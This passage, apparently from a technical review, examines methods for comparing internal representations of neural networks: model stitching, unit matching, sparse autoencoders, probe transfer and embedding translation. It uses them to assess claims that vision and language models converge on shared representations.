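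The method also worked on larger networks, though not at every cut. The table gives the accuracy at the earliest and latest cuts, along with the accuracy of the receiver alone. The receiver's accuracy is for its own task, except in the case of the stylized network, where it is for ordinary ImageNet photographs. That network scores 60 percent on ordinary photographs and 56 percent on stylized ones.

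| Sender | Receiver | Earliest cut | Latest cut | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on ImageNet, shown ten classes of photograph | Network trained on ten kinds of birdsong | 15% | 88% | 78% |
| Clustered noise with 1,000 classes | Network trained on ImageNet | 5% | 100% | 76% |
| Network trained on ImageNet | Network trained on stylized ImageNet | 58% | 74% | 60% |
| Network trained on stylized ImageNet | Network trained on ImageNet | 11% | 49% | 76% |

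Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet tend to rely on texture. Stylized ImageNet replaces the texture of each photograph, so a network trained on it has to rely on shape. Stitching between the two kinds of network worked at some cuts in one direction and failed in the other. Smith and colleagues attribute the failure to the stylized network's lower accuracy rather than to its use of different cues.

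They also found that a gain in accuracy doesn't show that the sender has the better representation. The color network improved the digit network, but the digit network also raised the color network's accuracy from 68.6 to 98.5 percent on the same images. Stitching the digit network to itself raised its accuracy from 97.8 to 99.5 percent, so the connecting layer itself contributed to the gain. This complicates Bansal and colleagues' argument that more training data lead to better versions of the same representation. A gain supports that argument only if it exceeds the gain from self-stitching.

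### Why separable clusters are enough

A classifier's late layers need only information about which class an input belongs to. If the sender puts the inputs of each class in a separate cluster, the connecting layer can move each cluster to where the receiver represents one of its own classes.

Suppose a birdsong network has four units, one each for robin, wren, owl and crow. The receiver is network A from the first example, which represents cats at (1, 1), dogs at (1, −1), cars at (−1, 1) and trucks at (−1, −1). The connecting layer can use the following weights.

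| Sender's unit | Receiver's unit 1 | Receiver's unit 2 | The receiver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 1 | 1 | cat |
| wren | 1 | −1 | dog |
| owl | −1 | 1 | car |
| crow | −1 | −1 | truck |

The combination now sorts birdsong perfectly, with "cat" standing for robin. It would work just as well if "truck" stood for robin, or with any of the other 24 ways of matching the four species to the four classes. A network that represents cats and dogs as similar has no advantage over one that represents cats and trucks as similar.

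A linear map with a constant can move k cluster centers to any k points if no center is a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed. This requires at least k − 1 units, and with that many, random centers almost always meet the condition. The last hidden layer of ResNet-50, the network in the ImageNet experiments, has 2,048 units for 1,000 classes, so perfect accuracy on clustered noise is unsurprising there. At earlier cuts, the connecting layer has less freedom because it must use the same map at every spatial position.

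Smith and colleagues tested the explanation in two ways. First, they stitched networks to themselves with the labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. The stitching worked, especially at later cuts, even though a network that can tell 7 from 8 must represent them differently. Second, they widened the noise clusters. Accuracy fell from 99.7 to 96.0 percent as the radius doubled, which was a small drop but in the predicted direction.

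The same explanation applies to some results with untrained senders. An untrained network can keep classes of simple images well separated. A linear probe on its early layers classified gray digits with about 98 percent accuracy and plain colors with 100 percent. Smith and colleagues successfully stitched untrained senders in several cases, so an untrained baseline can fail to reveal the problem when the task is easy.

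Training the connecting layer on a task the receiver never learned departs from the usual procedure. Even when both networks have learned the same task from the same images, stitching at their last layers mostly confirms that both are accurate, because any two accurate classifiers separate the same classes there, whatever cues they rely on. Successful stitching at a middle layer is better evidence of similar representations, provided that an untrained sender fails there and a linear probe can't yet decode the classes from the sender's layer.

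### Testing what the sender ignores

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, try to repair the method by testing whether the two networks are insensitive to the same changes in an image. For each training image x, they start with random noise and adjust its pixels until the sender's early layers respond to the new image, x′, almost exactly as they do to x. They then train the connecting layer on x′, with the receiver's response to x′ as the target. Finally, they measure how closely the stitched network's class probabilities match the receiver's on ordinary test images.

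Suppose the sender recognizes cats only by a colored pixel added to every cat photograph. It then classifies an image of noise with that pixel as a cat, while the receiver, which learned to recognize cats by their appearance, gives some other answer. The connecting layer learns to translate the sender's "cat" activity into that answer, so the stitched network and the receiver classify real cats differently.

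The target has to come from the receiver. The label of x′ is still "cat", so training on labels would hide the difference.

Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four kinds of sender into the same CIFAR-10 classifier: the classifier itself, one with a different seed, one that learned its features without labels, and one that relied on colored pixels. Under ordinary stitching, all four agreed closely with the receiver in the deep layers. Direct matching had the same problem, so its advantage in identifying layers doesn't make it a reliable test of shared cues. Under the new procedure, agreement dropped faster for each successive sender, and quickly fell to chance for the pixel network.

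Another test added colored pixels that neither network had seen in training. Ordinary stitching learned to use them, while the new procedure mostly did not. The new procedure also revealed differences between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes). Earlier stitching work had found these two types functionally similar.

The new procedure may be too strict. The generated images can be far from anything in the receiver's training data, and two networks may treat such images differently but agree on natural photographs. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an independent measure of functional similarity to check the method against, and they tested it only on image classifiers. With one large vision transformer, a version of the procedure didn't recover the perfect match between the network and itself.

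### Success in one direction and in both

Almudévar and Ortega explain what stitching measures in terms of usable information. This is the information that a predictor of limited power can extract from a representation, such as what a linear readout can recover. They prove that, for a fixed receiver and a given type of connecting layer,

usable information about the task that B's layer adds to A's = loss of the stitched network − loss of B alone, or 0 if this is negative

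A successful stitch from A to B therefore means that A's layer can supply all the task information in B's layer that B's late layers could use. But A's layer may contain much more information. If stitching also works from B to A, neither layer has usable task information that the other lacks.

Almudévar and Ortega recommend stitching in both directions and reporting the lower relative accuracy. If stitching A to B gives 0.98 and stitching B to A gives 0.60, the score is 0.60. In their comparisons between layers of image networks, the two directions often gave similar results but in many cases differed substantially.

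Usable information also helps to explain Hernandez and colleagues' results. An early layer contains all the information that later layers extract from it, but a linear connecting layer can't compute what the layers in between compute. Most of that information therefore isn't usable, and the early layer can't easily replace a late one. A late layer can replace an early one because it keeps the image's class, which is all that the test requires, even though it has lost much of the image's detail.

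The result also depends on the task. If two layers are equivalent for a detailed task, they are equivalent for any coarser version of it, but not the other way around. Almudévar and Ortega confirmed this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes belong to 20 larger groups. With rare exceptions, layers scored at least as high when the task was to name the group as when it was to name the class.

A label with ten possible values carries at most 3.3 bits of information, and one with a thousand carries at most 10. Two networks can both encode those few bits and differ in almost everything else they represent. Reconstructing the input is the most demanding task, and layers that are equivalent for that task are equivalent for every task that depends only on the input.

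Stitching can succeed in both directions even when two networks rely on different cues. The color and digit networks stitched successfully both ways because color and shape predicted the label equally well in the images used. Their representations contained the same information about the label, but this does not imply that they contained the same information about the images.

### Claims that a stitching result can support

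A stitching result can support several claims about two networks, but each needs different controls.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The sender's layer contains what the receiver needs for this task | The stitched network matches the receiver, while an untrained sender fails |
| The sender's representation is better for this task | The gain exceeds that from self-stitching, and the reverse stitch gives no such gain |
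| Two layers have the same usable information about this task | Stitching succeeds in both directions |
| Two layers represent inputs in nearly the same way | Direct matching leaves little error in both directions |
| Two networks rely on the same cues | Agreement persists on inputs that separate the cues, or in invariance-aware stitching |
| The sender's layer lacks something that the receiver needs | Stitching fails, although self-stitching with the same training succeeds |

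Even the first claim doesn't imply that the sender uses the information. The two linear networks have identical hidden layers, so each receiver gets the same activations it would get from its own network. They therefore stitch perfectly in both directions, even though they give different outputs for dogs and cars.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument that networks converge on common internal concepts relies partly on successful grafts between networks. A graft that preserves accuracy on a few classes supports this argument only weakly, because networks with quite different concepts could pass the same test. A graft would be stronger evidence if it preserved performance on a much more detailed task, such as predicting the next word of varied text, and also worked on inputs chosen to distinguish the concepts in question.

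## Convergence between networks of the same modality under stricter tests

Two networks that both process images, or both process text, can receive identical inputs, which makes them the most favorable case for a convergence claim. Researchers have tested such pairs more strictly by matching single units, repeating comparisons on other datasets, and trying to use information from one network in another.

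### Single units in networks with different seeds

The usual evidence that networks differing only in their random seeds converge is a high CKA between corresponding layers. Dominant datapoints that differ between seeds can make this score too low, and CKA cannot show whether individual units correspond.

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), one of the first studies of convergence, compared four image classifiers based on AlexNet and trained from different seeds. Each classified about 59 percent of ImageNet validation photographs correctly. The researchers correlated every unit with every unit in the same layer of another network, then paired each unit with its best match, a procedure called semi-matching. In the first layer, the correlations between paired units ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3, so some units had almost exact counterparts and others did not. The average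 correlation was highest in the first and fifth layers and lowest in the fourth.

Some matches became much worse when each unit had to have its own partner. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might use six units to represent faces while the other uses five, which leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. They concluded that the networks shared a core of features, as well as some low-dimensional subspaces that each network spanned with different units.

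Semi-matching favors wide layers. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, give an example with two unrelated networks of three units each and a third network that contains copies of all six units. Semi-matching from either small network to the large one gives a perfect 1. Their alternative, soft matching, gives 0.5, because half of the large network's units have no counterpart:

soft matching score = max Σ Pᵢⱼ · corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)

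The table P divides each unit's weight among its partners in the other network. Each row of P sums to 1/d and each column to 1/d′, where d and d′ are the widths of the two networks, so every unit within a network counts equally. If the widths are equal, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

In the example with cat, dog, car and truck, network B only enlarges one of A's units, so soft matching gives A and B a perfect score of 1. Network C is A rotated by 45 degrees, and soft matching gives A and C a score of 0.71. CKA reverses the ranking, with 0.86 for A and B and 1 for A and C.

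Soft matching searches for the best partners, so its chance level is above zero. In a layer of 512 unrelated Gaussian units, the highest of 512 chance correlations is about 0.03 with 10,000 inputs and 0.1 with 1,000.

Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one network's representation toward a random orientation and recomputed the score, a control that is impossible with a rotation-invariant metric. The score fell steadily in both early and late layers of ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. Rotation should have made no systematic difference if the axes of a trained network were arbitrary. Their likely explanation is that the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, so some axes suit the network better than others. This result weakens the usual argument for ignoring rotations, although the matches were far from exact.

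### Leaving some units unmatched

Soft matching still has to match every unit, including units that carry only noise. In *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) let a fraction of the units go unmatched. In a simulation, they compared a reference network of 100 units with two candidates. One had counterparts of all 100 units plus 60 noise units, and the other had 100 units, 80 of which matched the reference.

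| Candidate | Soft matching | Partial soft matching |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 counterparts, 60 noise units | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| 80 counterparts, 20 other units | 0.42 | 0.65 |

Ordinary soft matching preferred the wrong candidate because of the noise. The partial version chose correctly.

They then applied the method to two ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds. For individual units, they synthesized the image that most excited each one. These images were nearly identical for pairs from the best-matched tenth of units and clearly different for pairs from the worst-matched tenth. Selecting the best-matched units guarantees a high correlation on the photographs used for matching, but the synthesized images are new, so they test whether the match holds beyond those photographs. Rotation lowered the score even among the best-matched units.

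The method doesn't reliably measure how many units two networks share. The researcher plots matching cost against the fraction of units left out, then chooses the matched fraction from the sharpest bend in the curve. Kapoor and colleagues warn that when the curve is smooth, the apparent bend may be an artifact.

### Features spread over several units

Two networks can also have the same features without having the same units. In network C, each unit mixes both of A's distinctions equally, so the correlations are 1/√2, or 0.71. If a unit mixes n uncorrelated features equally, its correlation with a unit that represents only one of them is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features.

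Such mixing may be common, because a network can represent more features than it has units if only a few are active at a time. Interpretability researchers call this superposition and try to undo it with sparse autoencoders. These networks reconstruct a layer's activations from many more features than the layer has units, with only a few features active for any input.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tested whether superposition makes networks look less similar than they are. They trained small networks to compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 units. Networks with different seeds mixed the features differently, and nearly every unit's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. The researchers then trained a separate autoencoder on each network and matched the autoencoders' features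 instead of the units. The soft matching score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units but fell for those with 8, possibly because the two networks had kept fewer features in common.

In ImageNet classifiers, using autoencoder features lowered the score between two ResNet50 networks at a middle layer but raised it at a late one. Between two vision transformers, it raised the score at both depths, and by more in the later layer. These gains are evidence that matching networks unit by unit can understate their agreement, though Longon and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder may construct new features instead of recovering the network's own.

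In a regression test, one network's autoencoder features generally predicted the other network's units better than the first network's units did. But autoencoder features usually predicted the other network's autoencoder features less well than units predicted units. Longon and colleagues think this is because the reconstruction errors of the two autoencoders accumulate.

Sparse features also need their own baseline, because rare coincidences can produce fairly high correlations. Suppose two unrelated networks have 10,000 features each, and every feature is active on 5 of 50,000 images. By chance, each feature would share an active image with about five of the other network's features and correlate with each of them at about 0.2. If the features were ordinary Gaussian units instead, the highest chance correlation would be about 0.02. An average match of 0.2 could therefore be due to chance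 for sparse features but would be strong evidence of a real match for ordinary units. Shuffling the images and repeating the whole matching procedure would reveal this difference in chance levels.

In their experiments with small networks, Longon and colleagues used randomly initialized autoencoders as a baseline to check for gains that come only from a longer, sparser representation. They tested only image networks and left language models for later work. Failed matches are hard to interpret. Autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, so two networks may share features that their autoencoders divide up differently.

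### Different architectures

Claims that different architectures converge mostly rest on metrics that ignore rotation, or on linear regression from one network to the other. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) compares linear regression, Procrustes and soft matching on a common scale, the average correlation between one network's units and their reconstruction from the other network. Regression allows any linear map, Procrustes allows only a rotation or reflection, and soft matching allows only a pairing of units.

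Khosla and Williams repeated their rotation test on ResNet20 and VGG16, two convolutional networks with different designs. The score again fell as they rotated one network away from its own axes. It also fell for networks trained on different datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Networks can therefore share some single-unit features even when their architectures or training images differ. However, both datasets contain small natural photographs, and the rotation test checks only the orientation of the axes, not how much of the agreement comes from training.

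A stricter metric can also detect differences between architectures that a looser one misses. Khosla and Williams compared two convolutional networks and two networks with transformer layers with human brain scans. Under linear regression, the four networks looked about equally good as models of three visual pathways. Under soft matching, the convolutional networks fitted the pathway associated with object recognition better than the networks with transformer layers did, and all four fitted that pathway better than the other two pathways.

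### Different training objectives and datasets

A similarity score depends on the images used to compute it, so two networks might look alike on photographs of animals and different on medical scans. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested how far results from one dataset hold on another. For each of 23 datasets, they computed linear CKA between every pair of 64 vision models, which gave 2,016 scores per dataset. They then correlated the scores from different datasets.

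This correlation measures whether pairs of models keep their relative scores across datasets, not how high the scores are. If three pairs score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on another, the correlation is 1 even though every score has fallen by 0.3.

Across all pairs of datasets, the correlation between model pairs' similarity scores on one dataset and their scores on the other averaged 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.12, so ranking model pairs by similarity on one dataset predicts their ranking on another fairly well. The scores themselves were less consistent across datasets, especially those in the middle of the range. Scores on datasets of aircraft and medical images correlated poorly with scores on most other datasets. The broad pattern was the same when similarity was measured with RSA or with CKA using an RBF kernel.

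The consistency of the ranking is limited evidence of shared features, because a bias that depends on the models, such as the higher similarity that wide layers show by chance, can recur on every dataset and raise the correlation.

Ciernik and colleagues compared supervised classifiers, models trained to match images with text, and self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. They found that the training objective mattered more than architecture or size.

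- Image-text models had the highest similarity to one another.
- Self-supervised models were less similar to one another, but their relative scores were the most consistent across datasets.
- Supervised models were the least consistent, particularly when compared with image-text models.

The researchers suggest that labels and captions tie a model's features to particular categories, so the features generalize poorly to images outside those categories. The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the training objective from that of the training data. For instance, only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets.

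Ciernik and colleagues also compared CKA with differences in classification accuracy. On datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy usually had similar representations. On ImageNet the relation was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low CKA, possibly because varied photographs offer more cues, such as backgrounds, so models can succeed in different ways. They conclude that whether the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds depends on the dataset, so convergence found on flowers may not hold on ImageNet.

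### Language model families

The high CKA scores between language models of different sizes came largely from a few very large activations. Matching single units avoids part of this problem, because correlation puts every unit on the same scale.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for matching units in Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 models with between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters. They ran pairs of similarly sized models on about 10 million tokens of text and correlated every unit in one model with every unit in the other. They counted two units as a match if each had its highest correlation with the other, and called the matched units Rosetta Neurons.

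The number of matches followed a power law:

number of shared units = c · Nᵅ, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

where N is the total number of units. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared ones, so their share of the total falls by 60 percent. Larger models have more in common in absolute terms, but a growing majority of their units have no match. The same pattern held when the researchers required a unit to recur in three or more families. It also held when they compared image-generating models with vision models trained on several different objectives.

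The matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so the controls are important. Untrained networks produced few matches, and the number didn't rise systematically with network size. The trend also disappeared in trained networks when the researchers corrupted the alignment of the inputs. The growth in shared units therefore reflects something the networks learned about the inputs, not just a larger pool of candidate units.

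A unit that fires only on the first token of each text could match its counterpart in another model almost perfectly. The shared units probably aren't mostly of this kind, because their strongest responses shifted toward code and mathematics as the Pythia models got larger. These models were all trained on the same mix of data.

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law as a problem of limited space. Suppose the feature of rank r has importance r^(−β), with β greater than 1, and sᵣ measures how cleanly a single unit represents it. The network then solves

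maximize Σ r^(−β) · log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making an already clean feature cleaner brings less and less benefit. In the solution,

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for ranks below r₀, and 0 beyond, with r₀ proportional to N^(1/β)

The most important features get units of their own, while the rest stay mixed together in ways that differ between networks. The number of cleanly represented features grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than the number of units. With β = 1.67, for example, the exponent is 0.6. Because β is an input to the model, the model explains why the exponent is below 1 but doesn't predict its value.

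The model also predicts that shared units become cleaner as networks grow, while the others stay mixed. Measurements in both language and vision models agreed with this. In the language models, each shared unit's effect on the output became more concentrated on a few words as size increased, while this concentration stayed close to zero for the other units.

The researchers tested one shared unit, from Pythia-6.9B, on new data. The unit responds to JavaScript, and they used its activations to pick out JavaScript functions from code in several languages. Its F1 score, which combines completeness and precision, was 0.98, while an unmatched unit that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09. The researchers then trained a GPT-2 model further on the selected code, and it predicted JavaScript about as well as a copy trained on correctly labeled examples. They tested only this one deliberately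 chosen unit, but the result shows that a match between models can identify a precise category.

These results support partial convergence. The unmatched majority of units may still carry the same information, because the same features may be spread over several units, as in network C. Dravid and colleagues also note that networks may share computations that no single unit represents.

### Transferring probes and variables

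If two networks represent a concept in the same way, a probe trained on one should work on the other. But copying the probe's weights directly fails even between networks A and C. A probe that separates animals from vehicles in A uses only unit 1. Applied to unit 1 of C, it gives 1.41 for cat and −1.41 for truck but 0 for both dog and car. The probe classifies all four correctly after a rotation maps C's activations into A's coordinates.

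To transfer a probe from one network to another, the researcher first has to fit a map between them, preferably on general inputs without the probe's labels. A map trained on the probe's task can learn the task itself, as the connecting layer sometimes does in model stitching. The transferred probe should be nearly as accurate as one trained directly on the second network, and it should fail when the map is fitted to shuffled inputs.

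Success at a coarse task, such as telling sports news from other news, is weak evidence of detailed agreement, and it doesn't show that either network uses the information. Researchers can test for use by steering. They translate a direction from one network into the other, add it to the second network's activations, and check whether its behavior changes as the first network's did with the original direction.

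Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, developed a more precise test of this kind. It learns a rotation for each network that collects the behaviorally relevant information in a chosen set of coordinates, then replaces those coordinates in one network with the corresponding ones from the other:

new activity of B = Q_B⁻¹ · [(1 − D) · Q_B · h_B + D · Q_A · h_A]

Here h_A and h_B are the networks' activations, and Q_A and Q_B are the learned rotations. D keeps the selected coordinates and sets the others to zero.

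Suppose two networks have both learned to count objects and then produce the same number of response tokens. Network A has counted five objects and network B has counted three. If they represent number in compatible ways, transferring A's count to B should make B produce five responses while the rest of B's activity stays the same. Grant requires such transfers to work in both directions and within each network. A constant output or a correct class label is not enough, because the right answer depends on the other network's count.

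Grant applied the method to small networks trained on several number tasks, such as repeating a count, rounding it to a multiple of three, or giving its remainder after division by four. Recurrent networks could encode numbers differently depending on the task, even though all the tasks began with counting. This is evidence against the simple idea that one concept in the world leads to one representation. Grant also fine-tuned versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to be toxic or nontoxic, and the method detected differences between them.

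The rotations are still learned, so a successful transfer may depend on directions that the networks don't normally use in that way. Rotations are less flexible than unrestricted linear maps, but this could still happen.

### Translating between embedding spaces

Translation tests apply the same idea to a whole representation. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) lists several such methods that researchers often cite as evidence for convergence.

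Moschella and colleagues (2023) describe each input by its similarities to a set of anchor inputs. If the anchors are cat and dog and similarity is the cosine of the angle between activations, car becomes (0, −1) in network A. It has the same description in network C, because rotation doesn't change angles, so a classifier trained on A's descriptions can work on C's without further fitting. In network B, which exaggerates the difference between animals and vehicles, car becomes (−0.6, −1), so B's descriptions match A's only approximately. The method needs the same anchors in both networks, but it doesn't need a trained map between them.

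Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that an orthogonal map (a rotation or reflection) can translate between independently trained contrastive models, which learn to give an image and its caption similar embeddings (lists of numbers that summarize an input). This is more informative than finding an unrestricted linear map, which can usually fit any targets perfectly, even random ones, when there are 500 paired inputs and 512 dimensions. An orthogonal map can match one network's embeddings to the other's exactly only if the inner products between inputs are the same in both networks.

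Jha and colleagues (2025) translate between text embeddings without any paired examples. Their method relies on cycle consistency, the condition that translating an embedding into the other space and back should return the original. This condition isn't sufficient by itself, as the four points of network A show. They form a square, which eight rotations and reflections map onto itself. All eight are reversible and therefore cycle-consistent, but only one sends every input to itself. Unpaired translation can identify the right counterparts only if the points are arranged similarly in both spaces and irregularly enough to rule out the alternatives.

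Successful translation is harder to produce by accident than a high similarity score. If the test is to find each new input's counterpart among 10,000 candidates, chance accuracy is 0.01 percent, regardless of layer width. An outlier shared by both networks helps match only one input. The two representations that had a CKA of 0.99 but shared only one direction out of 101 would do badly on this test, because many inputs have nearly the same position along a single direction.

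Translation tests still need some of the same controls as CKA. Two very wide untrained networks of the same design have nearly proportional Gram matrices, so after rescaling, an orthogonal map can translate between them even though neither has learned anything. The range of inputs also matters, because a map fitted on photographs of cows in fields could translate between a network that responds to cows and one that responds to grass. Koepke and colleagues point out that some translation results come from restricted settings, although agreement about nearest neighbors does persist between networks of the same modality as the number of candidates grows.

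## Convergence between vision and language models under stricter tests

A vision model and a language model cannot receive the same input, so researchers give one an image and the other its caption, and treat the pair as a single input. Information found in only one of them limits how similar the representations can be. These comparisons are still the most important evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In 2026, three groups repeated the central experiment under stricter conditions, and each reached a different conclusion about what the models share.

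### The original experiment

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Some vision models were trained to classify photographs, others, such as DINOv2, were trained on images without labels, and the CLIP models were trained to match images with captions.

The researchers averaged the activations in each layer of a language model over the caption's tokens. For each layer of a vision model, they used the class token, an extra token that summarizes the image. They clipped the largest 5 percent of activation values, which limits the effect of outliers, and scaled every vector to length 1. They then computed mutual kNN with k = 10 for every pair of layers and kept the highest score.

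Language ability was measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of web text. A model that predicts text better needs fewer bits. Alignment with vision models rose roughly linearly with language ability, and better vision models also aligned better with language models. CLIP models scored highest, but they were trained on captions, so their scores are not evidence of independent convergence. The top score of 0.16 means the two models shared on average 1.6 of an input's 10 nearest neighbors.

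The result depended on how the researchers processed the activations and which metric they used. They found no strong alignment when they used only the caption's last token. To find out why CKA had shown only a weak trend, they restricted it to pairs of inputs that were close neighbors in both models and varied the neighborhood size. The trend was clear for small neighborhoods but became less conclusive as the neighborhoods grew toward the full set of images.

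The paper also includes a small study of color, which arranged 20 color words by their distances in language models and arranged colors by how often they occur near each other in photographs. Both arrangements resembled a standard map of human color perception. This is a rare case in which distances seem to match across modalities, but the image distances came from counts of neighboring pixels instead of a trained network, and the comparison was by eye.

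### Calibrated scores

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same images and captions with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which make 204 pairs. They calibrated the best score over all layer pairs by shuffling which caption went with which image. They then correlated each metric's scores with the language models' capability ranking.

| Metric | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
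|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| CKA with the unbiased estimator | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (DINOv2 models only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The raw correlation of 0.86 for linear CKA is compatible with the weak trend that Huh and colleagues found. A correlation measures how closely the scores follow a line, not how steep the line is, so a small but regular rise gives a high correlation.

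Gröger and colleagues conclude that calibrated CKA does not systematically increase with model size. This slightly overstates the result for linear CKA, since a correlation of 0.45 is well above zero, but the other versions of CKA support the conclusion. Calibration barely changed mutual kNN, as expected from its low chance level.

All 204 pairs scored significantly above the shuffled baseline on both kinds of metric, so the similarity itself is unlikely to be due to chance. By CKA, vision and language models are somewhat similar, but after calibration there is little evidence that they become more similar as language models improve.

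The researchers also tested whether the distances between an input and its neighbors match across models. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel depends on the distances between nearby inputs, and after calibration it showed no alignment. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on the distances between them. They describe this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. Networks with the same distances between inputs must also have the same neighbors, but the reverse need not hold.

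The same pattern appeared with 1,024 captioned videos. Calibrated CKA did not rise with the language model's capability. Mutual kNN did, but only for the two largest video models. The smaller video models seemed to limit alignment regardless of which language model they were paired with.

### Larger collections of images

With 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbors are the closest 1 percent of the collection, but many of them may not be very close. If the collection contains only three photographs of cars, the nearest neighbors of a car will include trucks and bicycles, and two models can agree on those without agreeing on anything specific about cars.

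Suppose two models sort inputs into the same 100 equally common categories but order the inputs within each category in unrelated ways. Among 1,000 inputs, each category has 10 members, so the models share nearly all of an input's 10 nearest neighbors. Among a million inputs, each category has 10,000 members, and the expected fraction of neighbors they share falls to 10/10,000, or 0.001. If k, the number of neighbors compared, instead grows with the collection to 10,000, the fraction stays near 1. Keeping k fixed while adding inputs therefore tests agreement on finer distinctions.

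Koepke and colleagues ran this test with DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. They removed duplicate images and captions, then searched for neighbors in larger collections, called galleries, while keeping the original 1,024 images and captions as queries.

| | 1,024 pairs | 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| Chance level for k = 10 | 0.01 | 0.0000007 |

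When k was 1 percent of the gallery, the score stayed steady at every gallery size. With a fixed k, scores between models of the same modality fell much less than scores between vision and language models. For the single nearest neighbor, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes scored 0.59 to 0.62, and two DINOv2 models scored 0.35 to 0.45. The difficulty of finding the same neighbor in a large gallery therefore doesn't fully explain why scores between vision and language models fall.

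A defender of convergence could argue from the last row of the table that the models share more than categories. The score fell by a factor of 17, but the chance level fell by a factor of about 15,000, so agreement rose from 14 times chance to about 12,000 times chance. If the models shared only categories, the score would have fallen by the same factor as chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so 1 percent agreement is far from convergence, however unlikely it is by chance. They also looked at the matches that remained in the largest galleries and found that most were near-duplicates their filter had missed, such as the same photograph cropped a few pixels differently. If that holds generally, the 12,000 figure is little evidence of what the models have in common.

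Reselecting the best layers at each gallery size didn't stop the decline, and neither did using larger models or models from other families. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with machine-written descriptions of about 480 words raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the gallery grew.

The link between capability and alignment also depended on the level of detail. In a gallery of one million pairs, stronger language models no longer aligned better with DINOv2 when k was 10, but they did when k was 10,000.

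Video and audio models showed a similar pattern in galleries of up to 100,000 items. As the gallery grew, their agreement with a language model fell when k was fixed and stayed level when k was 1 percent of the gallery. In small galleries, stronger language models aligned slightly better with the video model but no better with the audio model, perhaps because the audio captions were very short.

### Several captions for one image

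Mutual kNN relies on a one-to-one match between images and captions, which complicates these results because many different photographs fit a caption such as "town hall".

Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA on a dataset with 12 generated images for each caption. As they added images, the mutual kNN score fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA, which measures overall similarity, stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. An image's nearest neighbors were now mostly other images made from the same caption, but the language model had only one copy of each caption, so a caption's nearest neighbors were always different captions.

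Part of the decline in large galleries could have the same cause. Among a million Wikipedia captions, many would fit one another's images, even after exact duplicates are removed. The comparisons within one modality don't rule this out, because both models in those comparisons receive the same input. The long descriptions are a better control because they fit far fewer images, and the decline persisted with them. It is still unclear how much of the decline comes from the models and how much from details the captions omit.

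### Newer language models

If convergence continues, language models released since 2024 should align with vision models better than those in the original study did. Koepke and colleagues used the original study's 19 language models to fit a line that predicts alignment with DINOv2 from performance on a benchmark. They then checked how well this line predicted the alignment of 36 newer models. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the newer models' average alignment every time, and negative for worse ones.

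| Benchmark | What it tests | R², original models | R², newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC | science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | arithmetic problems | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The newer models partly followed the trend line on the two benchmarks closest to what language models train on. On the other four, models that outperformed the best original model did not align better with DINOv2, and alignment seemed to level off.

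R² was negative on all six benchmarks when the researchers separately tested language models trained only to predict text. This test excluded models with further training, for example to follow instructions, which could have made the newer models less similar to vision models. R² was also negative on all six benchmarks when calibrated RSA or CKA replaced mutual kNN, though CKA showed hardly any trend to extrapolate.

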